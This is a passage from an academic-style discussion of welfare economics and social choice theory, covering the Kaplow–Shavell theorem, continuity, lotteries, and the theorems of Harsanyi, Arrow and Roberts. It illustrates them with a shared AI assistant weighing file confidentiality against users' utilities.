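Kaplow and Shavell have another argument, which does not rely on continuity, about symmetric cases, where everyone is in the same position with respect to the policies on offer. Their example is road accidents where each driver is equally likely to be the injurer or the victim and faces the same costs and harms. Suppose a principle of fairness favours one liability rule, but overall well-being is higher under another. Since everyone is in the same position, following the principle of fairness makes everyone worse off by the same amount.

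They think this case is especially important because many moral theories test principles from an impartial standpoint. Examples include the Golden Rule and choice behind a veil of ignorance, where people do not know what position they will occupy. A powerful person might accept "might makes right" as a universal law. The test excludes that principle only if the person has to imagine being no more powerful than anyone else.

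Kaplow and Shavell claim that the symmetric case, in which everyone is in the same position, is enough to show that any notion of fairness conflicts with the Pareto principle. This goes too far, because the argument assumes that fairness sometimes outweighs a gain in well-being. It never does if fairness is only a tie-breaker, since in a symmetric case fairness then affects the ranking only when the options do not differ in well-being. Continuity is therefore still needed to exclude every non-welfarist ranking. But the symmetric case does work against rules that make fairness more than a tie-breaker, provided that fairness can conflict with well-being when everyone is in the same position.

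Chang replies that people in a symmetric case could unanimously waive their right to the fair option, and that this has no implications for the real world, where positions differ. Kaplow and Shavell answer that someone who endorses a principle must apply it consistently and cannot ignore the cases where it makes everyone worse off.

Simply setting those cases aside can make the assistant's ranking cyclic. Suppose the assistant follows weak Pareto whenever it applies, and otherwise keeps files private, using total utility only to choose between options that treat the file alike. Let X be an option that keeps the file private and gives utilities of (4, 5.5). The assistant ranks A above X, because both keep the file private and A has the higher total. It ranks X above B+, because user 1 is worse off under X and user 2 is better off, so weak Pareto does not apply and the assistant prefers the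 option that keeps the file private. But it ranks B+ above A by weak Pareto, which completes the cycle. Chang avoids such cycles only by giving up independence.

A defender of fairness could also object to how the symmetric case measures well-being. The drivers are in the same position before any accident, but afterwards one of them is a victim. Suppose that both end up with a utility of 4 after legal costs if injurers must compensate victims, and that without compensation the injurer has 7 and the victim 2. Each driver's expected utility without compensation is 4.5, so everyone's prospects are better, but whoever becomes the victim ends up with 2 instead of 4. Weak Pareto therefore favours abolishing compensation if it is applied to prospects, but not if it is applied to outcomes. Someone who thinks that victims have a claim against those who injure them could accept weak Pareto for outcomes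 only, and the symmetric case would then be no argument against compensation in this example.

### Continuity in money and continuity in welfare

The theorem assumes that a ranking is continuous in some good. This assumption is easy to confuse with stronger conditions about welfare. Cato and Chung distinguish several such conditions in their paper on sufficientarianism, the view that it is especially important for people to have enough. They describe each option by people's welfare levels and by its other ethically relevant features, such as rights and autonomy.

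Cato and Chung's Welfarist Continuity requires that if x ranks above y, then x also ranks above every option whose welfare levels are close enough to y's, whatever its other features. (The same must hold when x ranks below y.) They prove that a ranking satisfies this condition exactly when it is welfarist and also continuous in all the relevant features taken together. The condition rules out giving rights independent weight. If A ranked above B and the two had the same welfare levels, A would itself be an option whose welfare levels are close to B's, so it would have to rank above itself. Anyone who defended the Kaplow–Shavell theorem with this condition would be assuming welfarism from the start and would not need weak Pareto.

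A milder condition, Restricted Welfare Continuity, compares y only with options that have the same non-welfare features. This is close to what the proof uses, since both B and B(ε) disclose the file. If people's welfare varies continuously with their money, Restricted Welfare Continuity implies continuity in money. The condition does not presuppose welfarism, and Cato and Chung think non-welfarists should accept it.

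Cato and Chung compare two equal distributions of welfare, one that people have chosen and one that a paternalistic authority has imposed. They argue that someone who ranks the chosen distribution higher should still do so if it contained slightly less welfare. This position is coherent, but weak Pareto requires the chosen distribution to rank lower if it gives everyone slightly less welfare. The Kaplow–Shavell theorem therefore implies that non-welfarists who follow Cato and Chung's advice have to give up weak Pareto, at least where such options are possible.

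Cato and Chung also show that rankings based on how many people have enough are discontinuous at the threshold. One of their examples ranks options by how many people have sufficient autonomy and uses total welfare only to break ties. If a person is just below the threshold, a tiny increase in autonomy can therefore outweigh any loss of welfare. But like an absolute right to confidentiality, this ranking is continuous in money as long as money leaves autonomy unchanged, so the theorem still applies. The ranking places an option where two people have enough autonomy and welfare levels are (5, 5) above one where only one of them has enough autonomy and welfare levels are (6, 6). A ranking can avoid the theorem's conclusion only if it is discontinuous in every good that everyone wants more of.

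### Other versions of the theorem

Kotaro Suzumura published a related result in the same year as Kaplow and Shavell. His *Pareto principles from Inch to Ell* (2001) shows that weak Pareto, strong Pareto, Pareto indifference and a version he calls full Pareto are equivalent under mild conditions, which include the possibility of compensating people with money. If these conditions hold, anyone who accepts weak Pareto must also accept Pareto indifference.

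The proof above is not enough to establish the equivalence. Maximin and the rule that ties every pair of options are both continuous, and each satisfies some but not all of these principles, so Suzumura's conditions must exclude both. A welfarist who wants to use weak Pareto against independent rights needs only the step from weak Pareto to Pareto indifference.

Woo (2018), in *Kaplow–Shavell welfarism without continuity*, accepts that continuity is a problematic assumption and replaces it in the theorem with a condition called proximity preservation. The condition comes from topological social choice theory, which studies how collective rankings or choices respond to slight changes in their inputs. Roughly, a smaller change to the inputs should not move the result further than a larger one does. Woo argues that this is much weaker than any version of continuity and that careful evaluators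 should find it irresistible, because it stops small errors from being magnified. It is less clear how much weaker the condition is in practice, since with a continuum of options a condition of this kind comes close to implying continuity.

Cato and Chung also defend continuity on the grounds that nobody can measure well-being exactly. Without continuity, they argue, a small measurement error could lead to very different judgments about nearly identical situations. Chang thinks such practical arguments come too early. In his view, one should first decide how options would rank if all the facts were known, and only then decide how to act on imperfect information. An ideal ranking could be very sensitive to small differences, for example because they determine whether people would agree to waive a right.

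The argument from error against the tie-breaker has a further difficulty. Suppose A and B have equal totals, but the assistant slightly overestimates B's total and discloses the file. By the tie-breaker's own standard this mistake is trivial, because B ranks above any version of A with even slightly less total utility. The mistake looks serious only to someone who gives confidentiality substantial weight, and that person already has a reason to reject the tie-breaker.

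Measurement error makes the tie-breaker nearly useless in practice, since two estimated totals will almost never be exactly equal. A designer might try to fix this by letting confidentiality decide whenever the totals are within 0.1 of each other. That would be almost the same as giving confidentiality a weight of 0.1, and the assistant would rank A above B+, although both users prefer B+ for its extra cent.

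## Continuity with finite menus and lotteries

If a system can only pick one of three draft answers, it cannot improve one of them by a hundredth of a cent. The Kaplow–Shavell proof then fails, because it needs a slightly better version of the disclosure. Continuity restricts how a ranking responds to small changes, so it has no effect on a menu that contains none. A numerical score can then give rights some weight of their own and still satisfy weak Pareto. The amount of weight it can give them depends on the smallest gain that everyone can share.

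### A bound for finite menus

Suppose the system scores each option by adding up the utilities of n people and a term for rights:

S(x) = u₁(x) + … + uₙ(x) + R(x)

R(x) lies between 0 and r, and is higher the better x respects people's rights. Suppose also that whenever everyone is better off under x than under y, each person gains at least g. The sum of utilities is then higher under x by at least n × g, while the rights term can favour y by at most r. So:

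S(x) − S(y) ≥ ng − r

This is positive whenever r < ng, so the score satisfies weak Pareto. It still violates Pareto indifference, because when everyone is equally well off under two options and only one respects a right, the score ranks that one higher.

With 1,000 people and a smallest gain of 0.01, ng is 10, so the rights term can be worth anything below 10. A right worth 9 can outweigh a gain of 8 units to one person, or a gain of 0.01 to each of 800 people, but not a gain of 0.01 to all 1,000. The right therefore does far more than break ties here, but the limit on its weight falls as finer options reduce the smallest gain.

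| Smallest shared gain per person | Upper limit on the rights term, with 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 |

If the shared gain can be arbitrarily small, any positive rights term can make the score violate the Pareto principle. This is the Kaplow–Shavell result for scores of this form.

The number of people matters when goods cannot be divided. Kaplow and Shavell told Chang that it makes no difference, but their answer relied on dividing a peanut among a million people. If the peanut cannot be divided, a larger population allows more weight on a right that protects one person, but not on a right that an option can violate for everyone at once. Suppose a policy could disclose all 1,000 users' files and each user's confidentiality is worth c. The rights term can then reach 1,000c, so the bound requires c to be below 0.01.

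The bound also assumes the worst case, so it is conservative. A designer with a short menu can instead check each pair in which everyone prefers one option but the rights term favours the other. In the shared assistant example, the only such pair is A and B+, where the total gain is 0.02, so confidentiality can be worth anything below 0.02. If B+ gave each user a full unit of utility instead of a cent, the limit would be 2.

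If the designer sets a new weight for each menu, the weight of a right oddly depends on which amounts of compensation are available, and rankings can reverse. Let E be an option that discloses the file and gives utilities of (5, 6). If A and E are the only options, neither is better for both users, so the designer can give confidentiality a weight of 1.5 and rank A first, by 11.5 to 11. Adding B+ forces the weight below 0.02, and E now ranks above A, although B+ ranks below E and nobody would choose it. A designer can avoid such reversals by using one weight for every menu, but that weight must be small enough for the finest menu the system will ever face.

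### Quantities that vary finely

Many menus that look short are samples from a much finer range of options. Kaplow and Shavell's examples include spending on courts and the amount of a good each person has. A company that runs an assistant can lower its price by a fraction of a cent per request, return answers a few milliseconds sooner, or change the probability with which the assistant gives each answer.

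However, nobody notices a millisecond, so it may not make anyone better off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, describe a measure of well-being that would support this view. It treats well-being as pleasure and counts the smallest steps of pleasure that a person can detect. On this measure nobody can gain less than one step, so g has a lower limit even if prices and waiting times vary continuously. This defence is less convincing if utilities represent preferences, since people may prefer a lower price without feeling any difference. It also fails for probabilities, because a very small chance of a noticeable benefit still raises a person's expected well-being.

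### How lotteries restore the premise

A lottery assigns a probability to each of several outcomes. A person's expected utility from it is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose the system has to rank lotteries as well as guaranteed outcomes, and weak Pareto applies to people's expected utilities.

Continuity in probabilities requires that if Z ranks above A and A ranks above B, then A also ranks above a lottery that gives some small enough chance of Z and B otherwise. (The usual axiom also requires that the lottery rank above A when the chance of Z is large enough.) This condition and weak Pareto together rule out ranking A above B when both give everyone the same expected utility, provided that some option Z is better for everyone than B.

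1. Suppose the system ranks A above B. Everyone is better off under Z than under B, and therefore than under A, so weak Pareto ranks Z above A.
2. By continuity, there is some positive probability q such that A ranks above the lottery that gives Z with probability q and B otherwise.
3. Each person's expected utility from that lottery is (1 − q) times their utility from B plus q times their utility from Z. This is higher than their utility from B, which equals their utility from A.
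4. Weak Pareto therefore ranks the lottery above A, which contradicts step 2.

In the shared assistant example, A and B each give both users a utility of 5. Let Z be an option that discloses the file but gives both users a free year of service, with utilities of 10. A lottery that yields Z with a 1% chance and B otherwise gives each user an expected utility of 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 10 = 5.05, so both prefer it to A. A designer who thinks that confidentiality is worth more than a 1% chance of a free year has to rank A above the lottery, against the wishes of both users. If the designer thinks confidentiality is worth less than that, a lottery with a smaller chance of Z leads to the same conflict. The argument requires only three outcomes and no divisible goods.

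This matters for language models because they usually draw their answers at random, so a developer who compares two versions of a model is comparing lotteries. A system that could set probabilities only in steps of 1% would still have a finite menu. The smallest shared gain would be 0.05 for each user, so the confidentiality term would have to be less than 0.1. With steps of one in a million, it would have to be less than 0.00001.

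One response is to apply weak Pareto only to final outcomes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that several critics of Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, discussed below, do this. Suppose the assistant ranks lotteries by their expected score, where the score is total utility plus 1 if the file stays private. A scores 11, B scores 10 and Z scores 20. This ranking is continuous in probabilities and satisfies weak Pareto for the three outcomes. But it places A above a lottery with a 9% chance of Z and a 91% chance of B, which scores 10.9, although each user's expected utility from that lottery is 5.45.

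A common reason for restricting the principle this way is that a lottery can be attractive to everyone in advance yet certain to leave somebody badly off. That reason does not apply here, because each user ends up with either 5 or 10 and so never does worse than under A. To justify the ranking to these users, the designer would have to appeal to the importance of confidentiality itself.

### Rankings that are discontinuous in probabilities

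Another response is to give up continuity in probabilities. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem. If a ranking of lotteries satisfies all the axioms of expected utility theory except continuity, a list of expected utilities in order of priority can represent it. The lottery with the higher first entry ranks higher, the second entries matter only if the first are tied, and so on. If continuity also holds, the list has a single entry, the ordinary case of one numerical reward.

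The rule that uses confidentiality to break ties fits this form, with expected total utility as the first entry and the probability that the file stays private as the second. A has (10, 1), B has (10, 0), and the lottery with a 1% chance of Z has (10.1, 0). The lottery ranks above A, as weak Pareto requires, and A ranks above B. But as with money, any shared gain in expected utility, however small, outweighs confidentiality.

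Shakerinava and colleagues consider the reverse order of priority, for systems with a critical safety requirement. They define a condition called Safety First, under which a lottery with any chance of a critically unsafe outcome is worse than every lottery with no such chance. This violates continuity, because the unsafe lottery stays below all the safe ones as that chance shrinks, and jumps above some of them only when the chance reaches zero.

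If the unsafe outcome is a disclosure, the rule also violates weak Pareto, because it ranks A above an option with a one-in-a-billion risk of disclosure even if that option gives both users a far higher expected utility. Almost every use of a private file carries some risk of a leak, and two risks are rarely exactly equal. A system that always minimised the risk first would therefore almost never consider its users' welfare.

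### Harsanyi's theorem

With lotteries, Pareto indifference can lead to a much more specific conclusion than welfarism. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries follow expected utility theory and that the social ranking does too. He added Pareto indifference, so that two lotteries tie if everyone is indifferent between them. The conclusion, in the form that Mongin (1994) gives it, is that social utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant:

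u = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b

The independence axiom of expected utility theory differs from the independence condition on social rankings. It means that mixing the same chance of a third lottery into each of two others does not change which of the two is better.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem with an example in which Ann and Bob share some fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana has a utility of 1 for each of them and a coconut has a utility of 0. An apple gives Ann 0.6, and a strawberry gives Bob 0.8. Let V(x, y) be the social utility when Ann gets x and Bob gets y, with V(coconut, coconut) = 0.

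First compare two coin tosses. In one, either Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, or both get coconuts. In the other, either Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, or Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann's expected utility is 0.3 in both cases and Bob's is 0.4, so Pareto indifference requires a tie. Since the social ranking follows expected utility theory, this means that:

V(apple, strawberry) = V(apple, coconut) + V(coconut, strawberry)

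Ann is indifferent between an apple and a lottery that gives her a banana with 60% probability and a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut either way, he is indifferent too. By Pareto indifference, V(apple, coconut) is therefore 0.6a₁, where Ann's weight a₁ is V(banana, coconut). The same argument for Bob shows that V(coconut, strawberry) is 0.8a₂, where a₂ is his weight. So V(apple, strawberry) = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂, which is a weighted sum.

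Pareto indifference is the premise that excludes rights from this formula. A score equal to total utility plus 1 for privacy satisfies expected utility theory, but it is not a weighted sum of the users' utilities, because it differs between A and B. Dropping continuity but keeping Pareto indifference would not allow rights into the formula. In *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) prove that, given independence for lotteries, Pareto indifference still makes the social ranking a linear function of people's utilities. Those utilities may be lists rather than single numbers, so a person can value love infinitely more than money.

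Pareto indifference does not ensure that the weights are positive. A system that subtracted user 2's utility from user 1's would satisfy it while working against user 2. Strong Pareto rules this out but does not determine the size of the weights. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) determine the weights by adding further conditions, including equal treatment of people. In one version, each person's worst option on the menu gets 0 and their best gets 1, and the system adds up these scores. If someone adds an option that Ann finds far worse than all the others, the differences between her other options shrink on this scale and count for less against Bob's.

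Sen objected that the theorem does not establish utilitarianism, because the utilities that represent someone's choices between lotteries may not measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that if utility is the square root of well-being, giving two people 5 units of well-being each yields a total utility of about 4.47, while giving one person 10 units and the other none yields about 3.16. The sum of utilities then favours equality. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer Sen by starting from a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk and assuming that it extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. This dispute is about which welfarist ranking the theorem supports, so neither position gives independent weight to rights.

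### Diamond's coin toss

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, the economist Peter Diamond (1967) objected to the premise that the social ranking should follow expected utility theory. His objection was about whether chances are distributed fairly. Suppose an assistant has time to do one more job today, for either Ann or Bob, who need it equally. The person it helps has a utility of 1 and the other has 0.

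| Choice | Expected utilities (Ann, Bob) | Sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Ann's job | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Do Bob's job | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | about 1.41 |

An impartial system ranks the first two choices equally. Independence for lotteries then requires it to rank the coin toss equally with them, because the toss only mixes two equally good outcomes. On Diamond's view, the toss is better because it gives Bob a chance he would not have if the assistant did Ann's job.

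Someone who agrees with Diamond can keep Pareto indifference for lotteries. The last column of the table gives the sum of the square roots of people's expected utilities, which favours the coin toss. This ranking depends only on each person's expected utility, so it ties any two lotteries that are equally good for everyone. It also satisfies strong Pareto and is continuous in probabilities. Diamond's objection therefore supports valuing fair chances but not treating confidentiality as a separate value, and A and B remain tied.

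Broader criticisms of expected utility theory have the same limit. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that rational agents need not follow the theory and that designers of AI systems should not treat it as the standard. If they are right, Harsanyi's weighted sum loses much of its support. But the argument with the 1% chance of Z does not use independence for lotteries, so it still applies to any system that respects weak Pareto and continuity in probabilities.

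Diamond's view is harder to combine with a system that ignores the past. After the coin has chosen Ann, the assistant can again either do her job or toss a coin, and the toss again ranks higher. Shakerinava and colleagues assume that past events do not affect how an agent ranks future ones, so such an agent would keep tossing and never start the job. The natural reply is that Bob has already had his chance, but a system can act on this only if its ranking takes account of earlier tosses.

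A fair chance also doesn't make the final outcome equal. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) draws a similar contrast between Harsanyi, whose approach treats people equally before chance decides their positions, and John Rawls, whose maximin rule protects whoever ends up worst off. Suppose a different coin toss decides whether both jobs get done or neither does. Ann and Bob each have an expected utility of 0.5, as they do when the coin chooses between them, so Pareto indifference ties the two tosses. But Ann and Bob always end up equally well off after the new toss and never do after the original one. Someone who cares about equality in the final outcome therefore has a reason to reject this tie, and Harsanyi's proof needs the same kind of tie for the apple and the strawberry.

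### Undecided users and small violations

Recent work on Pareto indifference under risk relaxes the assumption that people can compare every pair of lotteries. User 1 may be unable to say whether the compensation makes up for the disclosure, which is different from being indifferent, so Pareto indifference does not apply. Kurata and Nakamura's *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) represents an undecided person by a set of utility functions. The person prefers one lottery to another only if all of those functions agree. The paper reports a result by Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon that Pareto indifference still implies that each social utility function is a weighted combination of people's utility functions, possibly with negative weights.

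Kurata and Nakamura also consider a condition that requires the social ranking to leave two lotteries unranked when nobody can compare them. If both users were undecided between A and B, the designer could not rank A above B on grounds of confidentiality. The condition is demanding, because the users' indecision might be a good reason to use considerations other than their preferences.

Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, studies what happens if a system violates the Pareto principles only slightly. Assuming that social utility follows expected utility theory, Nascimento proves that it overrides unanimous judgments by at most some amount ε, measured on the social scale, exactly when it is never more than ε/2 away from some weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant, with no negative weights.

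The score that adds 1 for privacy shows where the half comes from. It equals total utility plus 1 when the file is private and total utility otherwise, so it is always within 0.5 of total utility plus 0.5. It can override the users' unanimous preference by any amount below 1. For example, it does so by 0.1 when it ranks A above the lottery with a 9% chance of Z. On a menu with only the outcomes A, B and Z, it never overrides a unanimous preference.

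## Independence across different sets of preferences

The examples so far have taken the users' utilities as given. But a developer writes an assistant's rule before knowing who will use it, and the same rule has to rank options both for people who care deeply about privacy and for people who hardly care about it. Independence connects the rankings that a rule gives for different profiles. Together with Pareto indifference, it implies that a single ranking of utility vectors applies to everyone the assistant will serve.

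### The multi-profile theorem

Hammond (2021), in *Roberts' weak welfarism theorem*, states the standard result, which he credits to Claude d'Aspremont, Louis Gevers and Sen. It concerns aggregation rules for at least three options that meet three conditions:

- **Unrestricted profiles.** The rule gives a complete and transitive ranking for every possible profile of utility functions.
- **Pareto indifference.** If everyone has the same utility under x as under y, the two options tie.
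- **Independence.** If each person's utilities for x and y are the same in two profiles, the rule ranks x and y the same way in both.

The theorem is that there is then a single complete and transitive ranking of utility vectors, R\*, such that, in every profile, x ranks at least as high as y if and only if U(x) ranks at least as high as U(y) under R\*.

To see why, suppose that in some profile x has the vector u, y has the vector v, and x ranks at least as high as y. Let z be a third option.

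1. Take a profile in which x has u while y and z both have v. By independence, x still ranks at least as high as y. By Pareto indifference, y ties with z. So x ranks at least as high as z.
2. By independence, x therefore ranks at least as high as z in every profile where x has u and z has v.
3. The same argument can replace x with another option that has u. Replacing one option at a time leads from the pair (x, y) to any other pair. Even the reverse pair is within reach, by going from (x, y) to (x, z), then to (y, z), then to (y, x).

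So in every profile, any option with vector u ranks at least as high as any option with vector v. This defines the relation R\*, which is complete because any two vectors occur together in some profile, and transitive because any three vectors can belong to three options in the same profile.

The reversal in step 3 removes any special treatment of confidentiality. Suppose the assistant keeps a file private when privacy gives two users (5, 5) and disclosure gives them (4, 7). If another two users get (5, 5) from disclosure and (4, 7) from privacy, the assistant must disclose their file.

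R\* can still treat people unequally. A rule that always gives user 1 double weight meets all three conditions, even if the developer's reason is that user 1 pays for the service. To exclude such reasons, a profile must also record who pays under each option. Independence then requires the same ranking of x and y in two profiles only if both the utilities and the payment records for x and y match. The proof still works, because Pareto indifference ranks options with equal utilities equally, no matter who pays. But the proof needs profiles in which different people pay under different options. Some facts, such as who did the work last year, are the same under every available option, so the proof cannot exclude them.

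### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem covers the case where a profile contains only rankings. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005) restate it in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*: if a rule gives a complete and transitive social ranking of at least three options for every profile of rankings, and satisfies weak Pareto and independence, then it has a dictator, a person whose strict preferences the social ranking always follows.

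The multi-profile theorem is easy to illustrate with two people. If only rankings count, replacing a person's utilities with other numbers in the same order cannot affect the social ranking. Fleurbaey and Mongin use a diagram based on one by the economist Paul Samuelson, but the argument also works in numbers. The vector (6, 3) is better than (5, 5) for user 1 and worse for user 2. Changing user 1's 6 to a 9 and user 2's 3 to a 1 gives (9, 1) without altering either person's order. So every vector that is better than (5, 5) for user 1 and worse for user 2 must rank on the same side of (5, 5).

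These vectors cannot all tie with (5, 5), because (7, 4) and (6, 3) would then tie with each other, and weak Pareto ranks (7, 4) above (6, 3). If they all rank above (5, 5), user 1 wins every disagreement, because renumbering turns this comparison into any other in which the users disagree. Weak Pareto settles the cases where the users agree, and transitivity settles those where user 2 is indifferent. User 1 is therefore a dictator. If the vectors all rank below (5, 5), user 2 is the dictator instead.

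Arrow assumed weak Pareto but not Pareto indifference, so he could not start from R\*. The usual proof first shows that a person who can prevail against everyone else on one pair of options can do so on every pair. Fleurbaey and Mongin point out that this step amounts to neutrality, the requirement that the rule treat two pairs of options alike whenever people's preferences over them are alike. Neutrality excludes any rule that lets Ann decide about her bedroom but not about the hall.

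Samuelson objected that a society has only one set of preferences, so its ranking need not be consistent with rankings for preferences that nobody has. Sen and Arrow replied that Samuelson also wanted a ranking for any society, whatever its preferences, and that the question was how the rankings for different societies should be related. Fleurbaey and Mongin agree, but they think welfare economists had good reason to reject Arrow's answer. A developer is in the position Sen and Arrow describe, with one rule for many groups of users. The developer therefore needs some view about how the rankings for different groups should be related, although independence may be the wrong one.

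### Roberts's theorem and its correction

In 1980 the economist Kevin Roberts asked what follows if a rule can use utilities and satisfies weak Pareto instead of Pareto indifference. He assumed unrestricted profiles, independence and a mild form of continuity. His conclusion was that there is a continuous function W of utility vectors, which rises whenever everyone's utility rises, such that:

if W(U(x)) > W(U(y)), then x ranks above y.

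The implication holds in only one direction. If W gives x and y the same value, the theorem does not determine their ranking, which can then depend on non-welfare information. One example is the rule that ranks options by total utility, which serves as W, and uses confidentiality to break ties.

Unrestricted profiles play the same role here as the divisible good in Kaplow and Shavell's argument, so giving a right some weight of its own can violate weak Pareto even on a short menu. A weight of 0.015 for confidentiality respects weak Pareto on the menu of A, B and B+. But for two other users who gain only 0.005 each from B+, the same weight ranks A first even though both prefer B+. The designer could avoid this if users reported their utilities only as whole stars from one to five. Two users who both gain would then gain at least two stars in total, so confidentiality could have any weight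 below two stars without violating weak Pareto.

Tie-breaking can also matter more than it seems to, depending on W. If W is the utility of the worst-off person, keeping the file private, with utilities (5, 5), ties with disclosing it, with utilities (5, 9). A rule that breaks ties in favor of confidentiality keeps the file private, which leaves user 2 with 4 fewer units of utility. This rule violates strong Pareto but satisfies all of Roberts's conditions.

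Hammond found a mistake in the theorem. Roberts's continuity condition requires that, for any profile and any positive limit, it is possible to lower everyone's utility for every option by positive amounts below that limit without changing the social ranking. The amounts can differ between people and options. Hammond shows that this condition is too weak, using a rule for two people that ranks utility vectors by a function that is discontinuous at (0, 0). The function is 0 at (0, 0), about 0.26 at (3, −2), and 1 at (2t, −t) for every positive t. So (0.002, −0.001) ranks above (3, −2), which ranks above (0, 0).

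No continuous W fits this rule. As t shrinks, (2t, −t) approaches (0, 0) while staying above (3, −2), so W cannot be lower at (0, 0) than at (3, −2). It cannot be higher either, since (3, −2) ranks above (0, 0), so W must be equal at the two points. By the same reasoning, W has that value at (3.1, −1.9) too. But (3.1, −1.9) is better for both people than (3, −2), so W should be higher there.

Hammond repairs this with a condition called pairwise continuity. For any small limit ε, there must be a fixed amount δ that works for all profiles and all pairs of options. If x ranks above y in one profile, x must still rank above y in another profile where x is worse for everyone by more than δ and y is worse for nobody by ε or more. His example violates this condition because, once t is small enough, lowering both utilities in (2t, −t) by δ moves the vector across the discontinuity.

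The correction will seldom matter to a designer. Pairwise continuity holds if adding the same constant to everyone's utilities never changes the ranking, as with total utility and maximin. Hammond notes that five of Roberts's six assumptions about how far utilities are comparable guarantee this.

### Welfare functions in engineering and AI

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, use these theorems as a foundation for an AI system that sets taxes and public spending. They take it as common ground that a reasonable rule satisfies weak Pareto, independence and unrestricted profiles, along with equal treatment of people and an assumption about how comparable utilities are. From Roberts's theorem they infer that the best state of society must maximise some function W, and they define an aligned agent as one that maximises the expected sum of W over time,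 with less weight on the future. For W they use a family of averages that runs from the lowest utility in society to the highest, with the ordinary mean in between.

They conclude that non-welfare information, including the AI system's own judgment, can only break ties and "cannot be detrimental to the society". That is true if W measures everything that can harm a society. But if W is the lowest utility, which their family includes, a tie-breaker could make user 2 lose the 4 units in the example above. More importantly, they assume independence, which a defender of fairness has good reason to dispute.

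Hall and colleagues give engineers a similar theorem, based on weak Pareto, independence and a stronger form of continuity. This continuity condition requires that if x ranks at least as high as y in every profile in a sequence, it also does so in the profile that the sequence approaches. The condition also excludes tie-breakers, because a rule that uses confidentiality to break ties ranks B above A when B has any bonus, however small, but ranks A above B when the bonus is zero. With this condition, a continuous function of people's costs represents the entire ranking, including ties.

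Hall and colleagues defend independence by showing what can go wrong without it. Suppose a system divides each person's cost by the range of costs that person faces across all the options, then adds the results. For two people, options x, y and z have costs of (2, 4), (4, 2) and (3, 3), so both ranges are 2 and x ties with y at 3. If the costs of z change to (1, 8), the ranges become 3 and 6. Option x now scores 4/3 and y scores 5/3, so x wins, although the costs of x and y have not changed. They warn that someone could manipulate the ranking by altering how people evaluate an irrelevant option.

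*A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (Matt, Shilov and Bolognani, 2026) drops independence. It studies the grid operator's problem from the first section, with households that generate solar power, and does not assume that a kilowatt is worth as much to one household as to another. Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem shows that, without this assumption, only rules with a dictator satisfy both weak Pareto and independence. The paper therefore lets the ranking depend on two reference points for each household, a fallback level and the most it could hope for. Its rule, named after Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, measures what fraction of the way each household gets from the first level to the second and makes the smallest fraction as large as possible.

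The choice of reference points can change how much each party gets. Suppose two households could generate 10 and 5 kilowatts, they use 4 and 1 themselves, and the network can handle 9 in total. If the reference point is zero, each household generates 60% of its potential, which is 6 and 3 kilowatts. If the reference point is each household's own use, each generates that amount plus 40% of the gap between it and its potential, which is 6.4 and 2.6 kilowatts. Matt and colleagues treat this choice as a decision about how much access to the grid each household is entitled to. Relaxing independence therefore makes the rule depend again on entitlements, a typical kind of non-welfare information.

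### The exchange of 2003 and 2004

Kaplow and Shavell's theorem does not include an independence condition. In a comment with the same title as their article, Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang (2003) accepted the result for a society with a single profile of utility functions. But they pointed out that social choice theorists use "welfarism" for the view that the same ranking of utility vectors applies to all profiles. Deriving this view requires further assumptions, such as independence.

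Egalitarian equivalence, a fairness criterion that Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed in 1978, shows what the objection leaves open. It measures what each person has by the share of all the available goods that they would find exactly as good, and ranks options by the smallest of these shares. Fleurbaey and Mongin use it as an example of a sensible social ranking that has no dictator and needs only people's own preferences. Fleurbaey and François Maniquet have developed related criteria.

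Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing up the assistant's time and storage. Under x, Ann finds her part as good as 40% of everything and Bob finds his as good as 60%. Under y, the figures are 50% and 45%. The criterion ranks y higher because its smallest share is 45% instead of 40%. Now suppose Bob's tastes change so that he values any given share of everything more, but his utilities under x and y stay the same. He now finds his part as good as 50% under x and 35% under y, so x ranks higher. This violates independence because the ranking of x and y has changed even though nobody's utility for either has.

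Yet the criterion respects weak Pareto, since an option that everyone prefers gives everyone a larger equivalent share. It is also welfarist within any one profile, because each person's share depends only on their utility, so two options with the same utilities always tie. In 2000, Chang had mentioned a more general way to build such rules. A society can rank utility vectors by a continuous function that rises with everyone's utility, but let facts about fairness determine its shape.

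Kaplow and Shavell replied in 2004 that they agreed with the comment but considered it beside the point. They distinguished the restriction that decisions within a given society depend only on people's utilities from the restriction that non-welfare information does not lead different societies to rank utilities differently. Their theorem was about the first restriction, which all the views they criticize violate. Someone who holds that the punishment should fit the crime prefers a regime where it does to one where it doesn't, even if everyone is equally well off under both. Such a person would not be satisfied if every society based its decisions only on utilities and fairness explained only the differences between societies. In a footnote, Kaplow and Shavell added that they also find the assumptions behind the second restriction compelling.

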